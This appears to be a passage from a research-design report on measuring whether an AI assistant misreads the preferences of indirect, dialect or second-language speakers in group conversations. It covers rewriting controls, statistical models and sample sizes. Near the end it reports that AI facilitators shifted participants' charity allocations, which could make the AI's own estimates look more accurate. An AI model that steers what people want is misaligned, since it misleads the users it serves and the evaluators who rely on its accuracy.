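The AI's gap is 20 points. The in-group listener's rewrite removes 12 points, so the AI was misreading remarks that somebody familiar with the style could follow. The speaker's rewrite removes the other 8, which suggests that the original words didn't contain enough information. In-group listeners have a similar gap of 9 points, which supports this. The AI does about as badly with indirect speakers as out-group listeners do.

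If missing information caused the whole gap, the in-group rewrite would leave the AI at 60%, and in-group listeners would score about 60% too. But an AI could score higher than those listeners. The models in the emotion study beat annotators who resembled the writers, so an AI may sometimes find information that people miss.

Researchers should also have writers from the relevant community rewrite plain remarks in indirect, dialect or second-language wording. Any change of wording can alter a model's answer, as it did with the consumer complaints, so researchers need a control in which somebody rephrases the remarks without changing their style.

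Li, Chen and colleagues have done part of this experiment, for tone. They rewrote one negotiator's messages in an assertive or an accommodating style and left the offers unchanged. The model identified that negotiator's top priority 52.5% of the time in the assertive version and 47.2% in the accommodating one, where guessing would score 20%. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.9 to 9.1 points. This is direct evidence that softer wording makes inferred priorities less accurate, but it is narrow because AI agents wrote all the messages, the experiment tested only one model, and the accommodating versions still stated every position instead of hinting at it.

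The same study found a larger effect that could distort a test's results. When the model was given priorities of its own, it was right 66.6% of the time if they matched the negotiator's but only 51.6% if they were the reverse. It seems to have attributed its assigned priorities to the negotiator. Researchers should therefore keep the organiser's preferences out of the prompt. If a product's prompt normally includes those preferences, researchers should test it both with organisers who agree with each kind of speaker and with organisers who don't.

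### How much wording matters

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, offer a way to summarise the rewriting results. They ask how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from what people mean, and how much from how they put it. Let $v$ be the AI's estimate of the points someone gives to the date, $I$ the real stake and $p$ the particular wording. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(E[v \mid p] \mid I)\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid p)\big]}_{\text{residual}}$$

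Dividing each term by the total gives three shares that add up to 1.

Suppose that when the date matters a lot, the AI's average estimate is 70 points if the speaker is plain and 30 if the speaker hints. When the date matters little, the averages are 20 and 10. Averaging over wording gives 50 and 15, each 17.5 points from their mean, so the intent term is 17.5² ≈ 306. The estimates for plain and hinting speakers differ from those averages by 20 points when the date matters a lot and 5 when it matters little, so the wording term is the average of 20² and 5², or about 213. If repeated runs on the same transcript have a standard deviation of 9 points, the residual is 81. Intent accounts for 51% of the variation, the residual for 14% and wording for 35%, which would ideally be zero.

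Kunievsky and Evans applied the method to 24 kinds of estimation question, on topics such as travel and personal finance, with ten paraphrases of each. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest Llama models and about 50% in the three larger Llama and Gemma models. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. Kunievsky and Evans warn that such sensitivity often correlates with dialect, accent or education, but they didn't test this. They made their paraphrases by translating questions through several languages and back into English, which would remove most traces of a dialect.

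The shares measure consistency, not accuracy. An AI that consistently reversed everyone's priorities would still have a high intent share. The shares also don't show which wording the AI interprets less accurately, so they can supplement each group's accuracy scores but can't replace them.

### Estimating the gap

Comparing two averages isn't enough, because speakers differ in how much they say, what they discuss and what role they have. A mixed-effects logistic model can take these differences into account. It predicts the probability $\pi$ that the AI gets speaker $s$ exactly right in conversation $c$ on topic $t$:

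$$\ln\frac{\pi_{sct}}{1-\pi_{sct}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Indirect}_s + \beta_2\,\text{L2}_s + \beta_3\,\text{Dialect}_s + \gamma_1\,\text{Talk}_{sc} + \gamma_2\,\text{Role}_{sc} + a_s + b_c + g_t$$

The $\beta$ terms estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others fixed. "L2" means second language, $\text{Talk}$ is how much the person says, and $\text{Role}$ might be whether they organise the lunch. The last three terms account for differences in difficulty between speakers, conversations and topics. The model can separate the effect of the speaker from that of the conversation because people change partners between conversations.

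The study needs a dozen or more topics, because accuracy can vary widely by topic. When Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 explain friends' views of restaurants, it matched the human labels for 70.8% of reasons about schedules but only 36.7% of reasons about what the whole group would accept. If indirect speakers gave more reasons of the second kind, their style would wrongly appear to cause the lower accuracy in an analysis that ignored topic.

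Controlling for talk time can also hide part of indirect speakers' disadvantage, since they may say less because others interrupt them or don't invite them to speak. Testers should report results with and without this adjustment. They should also express the results as percentages, because a coefficient is hard to interpret by itself. For example, a $\beta_1$ of −0.8 lowers accuracy from 80% to 64%, or from 50% to 31%.

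Besides the gaps, the report should give the accuracy for the worst-served group, with a margin of error. With many small groups, one will have a low score by chance. If the true accuracy were 80% in each of eight groups of 30 speakers, the lowest of the eight scores would still average about 70%.

An AI can miss objections or invent them, and overall accuracy combines the two errors. The *equalized odds ratio*, which Lequeu and colleagues use for predicted votes, compares groups of speakers separately on detected and invented objections. Suppose the AI detects 90% of direct speakers' real objections and 60% of indirect speakers'. Among speakers with no objection, it invents one for 10% of direct speakers and 20% of indirect speakers. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.67 for detected objections and 0.5 for invented ones. The equalized odds ratio is the smaller of the two, 0.5.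 A ratio of 1 would mean that both groups had the same rates. The four percentages are probably more useful to readers than the ratio.

### How many speakers

Suppose the AI is right about 80% of direct speakers and 70% of indirect ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3\big)}{(0.8-0.7)^2} \approx 290$$

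speakers. A gap of 5 points, from 80% to 75%, would need about 1,090 per group.

The formula assumes that results are independent, but people in the same conversation share a topic, a recording and a mood. The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ measures how similar their results are. If each conversation contains $m$ people from one group, the sample must be $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as large. With four people and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.3, so each group needs about 380 speakers.

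When each conversation includes both kinds of speaker, a noisy recording that lowers accuracy for everyone affects both groups, so much of its effect cancels out when researchers compare them. With two speakers of each kind in a conversation, the factor falls to about $1-\rho$, or 0.9.

| Conversations of four, $\rho = 0.1$ | Conversations needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four speakers of one kind | 190 (95 of each kind) | 760 |
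| Two direct, two indirect | 131 | 524 |
| Three direct, one indirect | 187 | 748 |

The table counts each person once. More conversations with the same people add some information, but less than new people would. The saving also depends on the two kinds of speaker having equally correlated results, which researchers should check in a pilot.

Mixed and single-style conversations measure different things, because people adapt to one another, as the Japanese managers did with Americans. Indirect speakers may speak more plainly in mixed groups than among themselves, or they may say less. The main study should use mixed groups, because most meetings that need an assistant's help probably include different kinds of speaker. It should also include some single-style groups to see whether the accuracy gap between kinds of speaker changes.

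Studying combinations of traits requires a much larger sample. To find out whether being indirect is a greater disadvantage for second-language speakers than for others, researchers have to compare the accuracy gap between direct and indirect speakers across the two groups. Detecting a 10-point difference between those gaps takes about four times as many people as detecting a single 10-point gap, or roughly 2,300 in total before allowing for correlation. Most studies will have to name one or two combinations in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

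Researchers also need to recruit extra participants, because a group can't continue normally when somebody leaves. Parisi and colleagues' second study needed 264 groups, by the formula they used, to detect the smallest effect they cared about. They recruited nearly 800 people, enough for about 265 groups, but only 225 groups finished. At the same rate of loss, researchers would need to start about 155 conversations to reach a target of 131 completed ones.

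Matched rewriting needs fewer people because it compares versions of the same transcript. The tone experiment had 320 readings of each version and a margin of error of about 4 points. Two unrelated sets of 320 would have had a margin of about 8 points, too wide to detect the 5-point difference.

### Letting the AI ask

The test should start with a silent AI, to show how accurately it can infer what people want from the conversation alone. Real assistants can also ask questions, so researchers should randomly assign other groups either an AI that may ask each group up to four questions or one that privately shows each person its estimate and invites corrections. They would then compare all three conditions for each kind of speaker.

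*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models discover preferences by asking. GPT-4o played a user with up to three hidden preferences. The tested model asked one question per turn and revised its answer after each reply, for up to ten turns in the advice and summary tasks. Another copy of GPT-4o checked whether the answer met every preference. Across all the tasks, the four tested models, all small and from 2024 or earlier, succeeded between 32% and 98% of the time. With three hidden preferences, they succeeded about 90% of the time on medical questions and 20% to 50% of the time on shopping.

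The order of the questions mattered. One user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and didn't like spicy food. GPT-4o mini asked about dietary restrictions on its third turn. Qwen2.5 7B first asked about regions, local dishes and festivals, and asked about diet only on its fifth. A group assistant that can ask each person only one question can't use it on less relevant topics. The models also often found a preference and then ignored it or only partly applied it, so an assistant that asks a good question may still record the person's preference incorrectly.

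The models satisfied more users when those users could comment on a draft as well as answer questions. In a summarising task, two of the models satisfied 80% to 100% of these users, compared with 64% to 80% of users who only answered questions. But the simulated users always told the truth and had no relationship to protect, and Tsaknakis and colleagues consider users this active unrealistic.

Nobody appears to have measured whether indirect speakers correct a wrong summary less often than direct ones. Politeness theory predicts that they do, because correcting a summary means contradicting whoever wrote it, and perhaps reopening a matter that colleagues think is settled. An AI may have less social standing than a manager, so correcting it could be easier.

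The correction rate matters because asking speakers to confirm the AI's interpretation could raise accuracy for every group and still widen the gap between groups. Suppose the AI starts at 80% accuracy for direct speakers and 60% for indirect ones. If direct speakers correct 90% of its mistakes and indirect speakers correct 30%, accuracy rises to 98% and 72%, and the gap grows from 20 to 26 percentage points.

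To measure correction rates fairly, researchers can show some participants a deliberately wrong estimate of what they want, equally wrong for each kind of speaker, and tell them the truth before the group decides. They should vary whether they ask about the estimate privately or in front of the group, and whether the question asks for agreement or for a choice. "Which of these dates would be hardest for you?" lets people raise a problem without contradicting anyone, while "You're fine with Sunday, aren't you?" encourages a polite yes.

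Evidence from real groups suggests that an active AI can draw out information. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator made people more likely to contribute, and so more likely to share facts that only they knew, but groups still struggled to use those facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 26 of 46 groups chose correctly in each of two conditions with an AI facilitator. The published odds ratio implies that about a third of groups without a facilitator did so. Both studies concern facts rather than preferences, and their tasks had a best answer, unlike choosing lunch.

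Asking also has drawbacks. In the charity experiment, 71 participants wanted the summarising facilitator to interrupt less, and one complained that "it just wanted me to repeat and clarify what I already said". The facilitators also lowered average allocations to one charity by as much as 5.5 percentage points compared with groups without a facilitator, apparently because the AI restated unusual proposals and gave them more weight. An AI that changes what people want can make its own estimates look more accurate. Researchers should therefore compare the silent and active conditions on how far private ratings move, as well as on how accurate the estimates are.

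### Two objections to the design

Sorting people into "indirect" or "second-language" speakers may encourage the stereotypes the test is meant to expose. A developer who reads that an AI misjudges indirect speakers might tell it to discount every polite yes from a Japanese user. Scoring individuals reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since readers will remember the group averages. The test should therefore never give trait labels to the AI in its main condition, and the report should show how widely results vary within each group. Labels may help little anyway, since models recognised emotions only marginally better when Li, Zhou and colleagues told them the age, gender and race of a post's author. Refusing to measure groups would also do harm, because a good average would still hide the people whom the AI misreads.

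The other objection is that equal accuracy is the wrong goal. Lequeu and colleagues imagine two groups with opposite views on two proposals, and a model that predicts 50% support for each proposal in each group. The model is equally inaccurate for both groups, so it passes a test of equal treatment, but its predictions hide the disagreement. In the lunch example, if indirect speakers cared mainly about the date and direct speakers mainly about the place, an AI that assumed everyone cared equally about both might show no accuracy gap and still be useless.

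This is a good reason not to report the gap alone. Researchers can also compare the average weight each group actually gives every issue with the AI's average estimate, and report the largest difference. Lequeu and colleagues do this with approval rates. Their best method still misjudged support in the worst-affected group by an average of 21.7 percentage points per proposal.

A better target than closing the gap is for the AI to infer what each group's speakers want at least as accurately as listeners from that group do, without becoming less accurate for anyone else. A developer could close the gap just by making the AI worse for direct speakers, which helps nobody. If listeners from the speaker's own group can't tell what the speaker wants either, the assistant should ask.
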